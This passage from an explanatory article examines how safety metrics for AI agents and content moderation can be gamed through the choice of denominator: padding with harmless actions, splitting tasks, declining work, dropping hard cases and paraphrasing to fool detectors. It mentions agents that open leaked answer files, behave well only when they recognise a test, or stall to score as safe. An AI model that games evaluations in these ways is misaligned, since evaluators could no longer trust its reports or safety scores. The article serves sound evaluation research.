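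OpenAI published the rates in both units together, so the difference between them is not evidence that it tried to make the problem look small. A headline that gave only the 0.01% would have been misleading.

Both figures describe what users bring to the conversation, not the rate of harm by ChatGPT. In the same announcement, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI says its changes cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The sensible denominator for unsatisfactory responses is the number of sensitive exchanges. If a tenth of replies to messages with signs of psychosis were poor, the rate of such replies across all messages would be only one in 100,000.

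In a 2026 post on recognising context, OpenAI writes that signs of danger can be subtle and spread over several messages, or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation. Counting messages might therefore miss a person who is at risk but never sends a single message that a reviewer would flag. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Such tests suit this problem better because their unit is the whole conversation, but they measure how a model behaves in the chosen scenarios and cannot show how many users are in distress.

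### Infections per catheter-day

Hospitals face the opposite problem, because avoiding unnecessary catheters can raise the rate of urinary infections per catheter-day. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient-days in a month (the total number of days its patients spend there), and patients have a catheter on 2,000 of them. Staff then stop using catheters in patients who don't need them, and who are also at lower risk of infection.

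| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter-days, higher-risk patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Catheter-days, lower-risk patients | 1,000 | 0 |
| Infections | 8 + 2 = 10 | 8 |
| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 5 | 8 |
| Infections per 10,000 patient-days | 10 | 8 |

Infections have fallen by 20%, and the rate per catheter-day has risen by 60%. A regulator who ranked hospitals by that rate would penalise this one for its improvement. Patient-days give the right answer here because removing a catheter doesn't change them. The two rates are linked:

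infections per patient-day = infections per catheter-day × catheter-days per patient-day.

The first factor on the right depends on how safely staff insert and look after catheters and on how ill the patients are. The second measures how often staff use catheters. If a hospital reports both, readers can see which one changed. Patient-days also have a weakness as a denominator, because a hospital that admits more people who would never need a catheter lowers its rate without improving anyone's care.

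### Equivalent posts with different scores

Even if a regulator fixed the denominator, a platform in Burnat and Davidson's model, described earlier, could still meet a limit on its average detector score by showing harmful posts with whichever caption, thumbnail or paraphrase the detector rates as mild.

Burnat and Davidson prove that this is possible whenever two equivalent versions of a post receive different scores. Their remedy has three steps:

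1. The auditor publishes rules for deciding which changes leave a post's meaning intact, and groups equivalent versions together. One of their example groups contains four sentences that express hatred of women with different verbs.
2. The detector scores every version in the group.
3. Each version receives the highest score in its group, so swapping one for another no longer helps.

They compared this with two alternatives in a made-up catalogue of ten items, where the platform maximised its own benefit under a limit of 0.20 on the average score.

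| Score given to each version | Harmful share of what users saw | Benefit to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 100% | 0.820 |
| The average of its group | 14.6% | 0.683 |
| The highest in its group | 7.4% | 0.672 |

In 500 randomly generated catalogues, the harmful share averaged 100% with individual scores and 11.6% with the highest score in each group. Using the highest score also reduced the platform's average benefit from 0.887 to 0.684, so a real platform would have a reason to resist it.

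The remedy also gives the auditor a guaranteed ceiling on the share of views that are harmful. If the highest score in every harmful group is at least α, each view of harmful content adds at least α to the total score, so the harmful share cannot exceed the average score divided by α. With α at 0.85 and the average score limited to 0.20, at most 23.5% of views can be harmful, whatever the platform does. If the detector scores every version of some harmful post at 0.05 or less, the ceiling is at least 400% and has no effect. Burnat and Davidson advise auditors to report such groups separately and not to claim a guarantee for them.

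Mistakes in grouping or labelling further weaken the ceiling on expected harmful exposure. In one of the paper's examples, α is 0.90 and each version has up to an 18% chance of carrying the wrong label, which raises the ceiling from 22% to 40%. Good average agreement among annotators is not enough to set this margin for error, because a platform could concentrate on the few posts they got wrong.

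Two separate solvers confirmed the mathematics on small examples, but Burnat and Davidson did not test a real platform. They invented the scores and, in their main simulations, assumed that every group was correctly labelled. In another example, they used sentences from HateCheck, a public set of tests for hate-speech detectors, but again invented the scores. The harmful share in that example fell from 47% to 17%. They also did not consider how a platform might try to influence the grouping rules before the audit starts.

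Their model describes a platform's choices as shares of what it recommends and leaves out the total number of views, so the remedy prevents gaming through the choice of version but not through dilution. If people watched twice as much, a platform could stay under the same limit while showing them twice as many harmful posts.

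## Measures that resist padding and what each gives up

Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks and takes 1,000 actions on them. Twenty actions are harmful, spread across 15 tasks. The agent completes 70 tasks without causing harm and gets stuck on the other 15. Four changes could alter this log without making the agent more careful. Recalculating each safety measure after each change shows which changes distort it.

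The results depend on some further assumptions about the log:

- Twenty tasks are hard and take 18 actions each, while the other 80 take 8 each.
- Of the 1,000 actions, 200 are opportunities for harm, 80 of them in hard tasks.
- The hard tasks contain 12 of the harmful actions, spread over 8 tasks. The agent completes 6 hard tasks safely.
- Two harms are serious, both in hard tasks, and count 10 points each. The other 18 count 1 point each.
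- Five tasks contain two harmful actions and ten contain one. The agent finishes all 15.
- The first harm comes with the last action of the fifth task, which is the first hard one.

The four changes are as follows:

- **Padding:** the agent starts every task with 10 harmless lookups.
- **Splitting:** the log records each task as two tasks of equal length. Where a task has two harmful actions, one falls in each half. Where the agent got stuck, it finished the first half.
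- **Inaction:** the agent declines every second task. The 50 that remain contain 10 harmful actions in 8 tasks, one serious harm, 100 opportunities and 35 safe completions.
- **Exclusion:** the company removes the 20 hard tasks. The first harm now comes at the end of the twelfth remaining task.

| Measure | Original | Padding | Splitting | Inaction | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms per action | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1.25% |
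| Total harms | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks with any harm | 15% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 8.75% |
| Safe completions per assigned task | 70% | 70% | 82.5% | 35% | 80% |
| Harms per opportunity | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Severity points | 38 | 38 | 38 | 19 | 8 |
| Actions until the first harm | 50 | 100 | 50 | 34 | 96 |
| Tasks until the first harm | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 12 |

Padding improves only the two measures that count actions. Removing the hard tasks improves every measure in the table, because each is calculated only from the tasks that are left. An evaluator can prevent this by dividing by the original 100 tasks, even if some are later split or excluded. Safe completions would then stay at 70% after splitting and fall to 64% after exclusion, so none of the four changes could improve that measure.

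A task completion rate can't replace a measure of harm. An agent that completes 70 of 100 tasks and stalls harmlessly on the other 30 scores 70%, the same as an agent that completes 70 and deletes a customer's data in each of the other 30.

| Measure | What it resists | New gaming it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Total harms | Padding and splitting | Doing less work, or recording several harms as one |
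| Tasks with any harm, fixed list | Padding and splitting | Declining tasks, or ignoring further harm once a task has gone wrong |
| Safe completions per assigned task, fixed list | Padding, splitting and inaction | Choosing an easy list, or a loose definition of "complete" |
| Harms per opportunity | Padding | Dividing safe risky steps into several, or adding easy ones |
| Severity-weighted harm | Hiding a serious harm among trivial ones | Grading serious harms as minor |
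| Tasks until the first harm | Padding | Putting easy tasks first, or stopping early |

### Safe completions per assigned task

The best-known version of this measure comes from *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a test of agents that operate websites under company policies. Its Completion under Policy is the share of all tasks that the agent completes without violating a policy. According to the survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), agents completed 24.3% of the tasks but only 15.0% without a violation. It also reports that agents broke a policy in over 38% of the tasks they completed, which is the same result with failed tasks left out of the denominator (24.3 minus 15.0, divided by 24.3).

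Completion under Policy does not count violations in tasks the agent failed. *ST-WebAgentBench* therefore adds a risk ratio, which divides the violations of each kind by the number of policies of that kind in the test. The agent cannot change this denominator, but it can keep the numerator low by giving up early.

Counting safe completions also helps show whether a safeguard makes an agent safer or merely less active. *NOMOS* (2026) presents software that turns a written policy into automatic checks and blocks any tool call that fails them. On simulated airline tasks, the published figures are consistent with 234 violations in 353 writes (actions that change a record) without the checks, and 3 in 116 with them. This 78-fold drop in violations combines about a threefold drop in writes with a 26-fold drop in violations per write. On retail tasks, the agent made about as many writes with the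 checks as without them and completed no fewer tasks safely, which is better evidence that the checks did not simply stop it from working.

The score itself can also use matched pairs of forbidden and permitted tasks, described earlier as a test for inaction. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) has 300 such pairs. In its strictest measure, the agent earns credit for a pair only if it looks for the missing evidence, does not perform the forbidden operation and completes the permitted one.

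### Safety pass^k: no violation in any of k attempts

An agent that handles a request safely once may not do so the next time. Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BARC-Bench* with 110 ordinary office requests in simulated workplaces. In one request, a manager wants to meet an employee about a formal improvement plan. The agent may book the meeting, but the whole company can see the calendar, so an invitation that mentions the plan would reveal private information.

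Each agent attempted every task five times, and the main score was

safety pass^k = tasks with no violation in any of k attempts / all tasks.

| Model | Tasks safe in all five attempts | Safety pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80 of 110 | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41 of 110 | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 of 110 | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 of 110 | 9.1% |

A more lenient score, pass@5, requires only one safe attempt out of five. DeepSeek's model scores higher than Gemini on it, 51.8% to 46.4%. Neither score shows which model breaks the rules more often per attempt. Together, the two scores are consistent with a violation rate of 57% to 82% for DeepSeek and 58% to 72% for Gemini, depending on how many attempts break the rules in tasks with mixed outcomes. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's 72.7% on the stricter score is consistent with violations in 5.5% to 27.3% of attempts.

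Extra actions cannot improve safety pass^k, and neither can picking the best attempt. But the score falls as k rises, so two scores are comparable only if k is the same. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of being unsafe, pass^5 would be 90% and pass^50 would be 36%.

Like a rate per run, pass^5 magnifies false alarms. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe attempts, with each error independent of the others, a perfectly safe agent would have a pass^5 of 77%. Li and colleagues found that their AI judge agreed with the majority verdict of three human reviewers on 90% of 300 attempts.

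An agent can score well on Safety pass^k without completing its tasks. Li and colleagues count an attempt as safe if the agent stops and asks the user for a decision, provided it has done nothing unsafe before that, so an agent that always asked would score 100%. They chose this rule deliberately because they wanted to measure harm rather than usefulness. They also kept only tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed about two thirds of the time or more, so the results don't estimate how often agents cause harm in everyday office work.

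### Harms per opportunity

Dividing by opportunities keeps lookups and small talk out of the denominator, but someone has to decide what counts as an opportunity. If the agent in the 100-task log split each of its 180 harmless opportunities in two, for example by paying refunds in instalments, the rate would fall from 10% to 5.3% (20 of 380). The evaluator can prevent this by counting orders instead of payments. Robots in the kitchen tests described earlier created more opportunities by dropping things, so even a carefully defined denominator can depend on the agent's skill.

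*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a paper about agents that lose track of safety rules during long tasks, uses opportunities to describe how risk builds up. It defines the hazard as the chance of a violation at the next opportunity, given that none has happened so far. If the hazard never falls below h, the chance of getting through n opportunities without a violation is at most

(1 − h)^n.

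With h at 1% and 100 opportunities, the bound is 37%. Unlike the compounding formula for actions, it doesn't require the opportunities to be equally risky or independent. It depends on the number of opportunities rather than the number of conversation turns, so adding chat that contains no opportunities doesn't change it.

### Weighting harms by severity

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, combine how often an agent breaks rules with how bad the violations are. They calculate the score in three steps:

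1. **Compliance** is the share of runs without a violation.
2. Each run with a violation receives the weight of its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The **harm score** is 1 minus the average of these weights. Clean runs do not enter this average, so they cannot dilute it.
3. **Safety** = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score).

If V of N runs contain a violation, and the severity weights of those V runs add up to W, the product in the last step is (V/N) × (W/V) = W/N. This is the average severity per run, and the safety score is 1 minus it. Extra actions do not change the score, but extra easy tasks would.

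Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give results for two OpenAI models on simulated airline customer service.

| Model | Tasks solved | Compliance | Harm score | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.936 | 0.400 | 0.962 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.949 | 0.375 | 0.968 |

For GPT-5.5, the calculation is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.962. These figures fit 78 runs per model, with 5 violating runs for GPT-5.5 and 4 for GPT-5.2, so the small difference in compliance comes from a single run.

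The harm score is misleading by itself. If an agent has one high-severity violation and three low-severity ones in 100 runs, its harm score is 0.56. If its developers fix the three minor faults, the harm score worsens to 0, because only the serious violation is left in the average, while the safety score improves from 0.98 to 0.99. In Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent near the top has a compliance of 0.97 and a harm score of only 0.25, while the agent at the bottom has 0.67 and 0.42. The higher-ranked agent's violations were more severe on average but much rarer.

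Someone also has to set the weights. In this formula, four low-severity runs count as much as one high-severity run, which may be far too generous to an agent that deletes a database. The AI judge's instructions describe scores of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula gives those scores the medium weight. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. A scale whose highest weight is only four times its lowest cannot represent that difference, but a steeper scale makes the result depend on very few events. If serious harms in the 100-task log counted 100 points instead of 10, two actions would supply 200 of the 218 points, and the total would fall by nearly half if one of them happened not to occur.

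Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities could hide rare disasters. The safety score itself can also hide them, since an agent that causes one catastrophe in 100 runs scores 0.99. Counting the worst harms separately avoids this.

A high safety score is weak evidence that an agent is useful. Three agents have perfect scores in Princeton's *Safety on GAIA*, which covers general research tasks. One solved 28.1% of the tasks, and the other two solved more than 70%.

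### Time or work until the first harm

If every action carries the same independent risk p of causing harm, the average number of actions up to and including the first harm is 1/p. At 2% that is 50 actions, and padding that halves the rate doubles the number to 100. Counting actions until the first harm therefore gives no more information than the rate per action. Counting assigned tasks or completed orders instead removes the benefit of padding.

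Many runs end before any harm occurs. Statisticians call these runs censored, meaning that the first harm would have come after the run ended, or never. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) handles this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients still alive when a trial ends. Its agents are supposed to keep waiting, and the event it measures is the first step at which an agent makes a claim instead. An agent that waits through all 20 steps is censored at step 20.

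Suppose two of four runs fail at steps 5 and 10 and the other two reach the 20-step limit without failing. The average failure time among the failed runs is 7.5 steps, which ignores the two best runs. Restricted mean survival time counts those two runs as 20 steps each and gives an average of 13.75 steps. It leaves out everything after the limit, so it cannot distinguish an agent that would fail at step 21 from one that would never fail.

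Censoring is much more common with well-behaved chatbots. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) studies how many responses to a prompt a model would generate before the first unsafe one. The chance that a response is unsafe may be one in a million, while an evaluator might sample only ten. The paper's method predicts a lower bound that the true number of responses should reach or exceed with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

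A score based on the first harm does not count later ones. An agent that makes one small mistake in its fifth task and none afterwards gets the same score as one that makes a mistake in its fifth task and every task after it. The measure suits harms that would end the deployment, such as leaking a master password, better than harms an owner can tolerate occasionally.

### Should evaluators report counts instead of rates?

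The argument for replacing rates with counts is that counts directly measure how much harm people suffer. A company cannot lower the number of injuries by adding harmless lookups, uneventful miles or extra messages. Counts also show when growth cancels out a lower rate. If a service doubles in size and halves its injury rate, the same number of people get hurt. For the most serious harms, a single event may be enough to require action, whatever the denominator.

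The main objection to a count is that it falls when the agent does less work. In the 100-task log, the agent halved its harms by declining half the tasks. Someone else may then do those tasks, and total harm can rise. Suppose the agent pays 10% of refunds without a check and the shop's staff pay 15% that way. If the agent handles all 200 refunds, there are 20 violations. If it handles only 100 and the staff handle the rest, the agent's count halves to 10, but the staff add 15, for a total of 25.

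Counts also can't be used to compare deployments of different sizes, which is why evaluators calculate rates. A count depends on how hard anyone looks for incidents, so a company can reduce it by investigating less. Rates have the same weakness because the count is their numerator.

The choice between a count of harms and a rate depends on whether the reader cares about the amount of use. A regulator responsible for total injuries does, because a popular product can do more damage than an obscure one, but a buyer choosing between two agents for the same job does not. Because counts rise with use, there is good reason not to rank agents by them, but that doesn't justify withholding them. A limit on the number of serious harms can be paired with a minimum number of safe completions, so that an agent can't meet the limit by doing nothing.

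### Denominators fixed in advance

Fixing the list of tasks before the test prevents the agent from padding it and the company from dropping the hard cases. It also gives every model the same work. But a list that stays the same can leak or become a training target.

Answers from fixed tests have leaked. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes an audit of its own set-up for GAIA, which found that agents could open a file containing the answers, tell from folder names which benchmark they were taking, and find copies of the benchmark online. The team closed these loopholes before publishing its final results. NIST reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when the data company Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosts many benchmarks. NIST also notes that such loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that do the tasks as intended. These examples concern ability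 rather than safety, but an agent that recognised a safety test could likewise behave well only for the test.

A fixed list of prompts may also differ from real use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the prompts of two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a scale based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. The benchmarks were designed to resemble actual attacks, but the comparison doesn't show whether they do, because the real queries came from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no public collection of real attacks large enough to check this.

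Matching real use is harder for agents than for machines with a narrow job. Aviation engineers can aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours because they know what a flight involves. Agents may meet any website, tool or instruction, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that there is no agreed distribution of demands over which to calculate a failure rate.

An independent body could fix the number and types of tasks beforehand and draw the actual tasks from a secret pool once the model is finished, so the company wouldn't know the list in advance. Kaur recommends independently controlled test collections, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that generate new versions of each task. Replacing tasks makes results from different years less comparable, though, so evaluators would also need to run older models on the new tasks.

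### What a record without harm can prove

None of these measures is informative if the test is too small to catch the harm. Suppose n independent trials produce no harm and each has the same chance p of causing one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 520 clean trials, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A higher true rate is possible, but it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

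Kaur calculates how often an unsafe model would pass such a test by luck:

| True harm rate | No harm in 520 trials | No harm in 2,100 trials | No harm in 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The first column of results corresponds to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Kaur concludes that tests of this size are good enough for harms that occur once in 100 trials but nearly useless for harms that occur once in 10,000. An evaluator who wants less than a 5% chance of missing a harm entirely needs 299 trials if the harm occurs at a rate of 1%, 2,995 at 0.1% and 29,956 at 0.01%.

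*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) passes a robot skill only if at least 95 of 100 runs succeed and none ends in a safety abort. Luck can decide the result, because a skill with a true abort rate of 1% would meet the zero-abort rule 37% of the time. One version of a skill for placing a phone on a stand passed with no aborts, and another failed with one. The study then ran the four skills nearest the pass mark 300 more times each. All four succeeded in 96% to 97% of runs, but their abort rates ranged from almost zero to between 3% and 4%. The version of the phone skill that failed had probably been unlucky. The study puts the upper bound on the abort rate after 100 runs without an abort at 3.6% rather than 3%, because its interval allows for error in both directions.

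**Near-duplicates.** The 3/n rule requires independent trials. If a model refuses one request for a bomb recipe, its refusal of a slightly reworded version adds little evidence. A standard correction divides the number of trials by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of related prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%. If all 520 were rewordings that always had the same result, they would amount to one trial, with an upper bound of 95%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. BARC-Bench is a case where it may matter, since 47 of its 110 tasks are machine-made additions based on the other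 63, and Li and colleagues warn that some test the same decision in a different situation.

Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led its older model Claude 2 to give a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would give 0.24%, but this is not a valid rate because 4 is a number of prompts and 1,640 is a number of responses. Users receive responses, but as Kaur points out, the rate per response can't be calculated from the published figures.

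The same mistake is easy to make with human attackers. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt, not 100. A failed attempt is stronger evidence of safety when the attack is better at separating acceptable models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's illustration, an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. If it succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio falls to 1.5, and a failure is weak evidence despite the attack's high success rate.

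Some dangerous tasks have several stages, and evaluators may test each stage separately because nobody expects a complete success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same clean record then supports very different conclusions depending on what happens after a failed attempt. If each of four stages has a 0.1% chance of success and the agent gets 100 attempts, its chance of finishing is about one in ten billion when every failure sends it back to the start, and about one in 275,000 when it keeps the stages it has passed.

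The paper applies this to an agent that failed ten tests at each of four stages. From these results, we can be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1% over up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but over only up to 10 attempts if they erase none. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a stage in real use than in the test, which the test cannot verify.

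### A short reporting rule

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result for a harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. Kaur's template for reporting a clean test has 22 fields. A shorter rule covers the main ways of gaming a denominator:

1. **Publish both counts**, not only the percentage. If the numerator is zero, add the upper bound.
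2. **Name the unit** and say who controls how many there are. If some units are near-duplicates, say how many independent groups they form.
3. **List the exclusions**, with the number of cases and the reason. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of errors in them, and safety scores rose for almost all agents.
4. **Give results by type of case**, including refusals and unfinished tasks.
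5. **Show the effect of harmless units** by recalculating the rate with twice as many of them.

For the original 100-task log, a report could read: "The agent took 20 harmful actions, 2 of them serious, in 200 opportunities (10%). It caused harm in 8 of the 20 hard tasks and 7 of the other 80. It completed 70 of the 100 assigned tasks safely, got stuck on 15 and declined none. We excluded no tasks. Adding 1,000 harmless lookups would cut harms per action from 2% to 1% but would not change the other figures."
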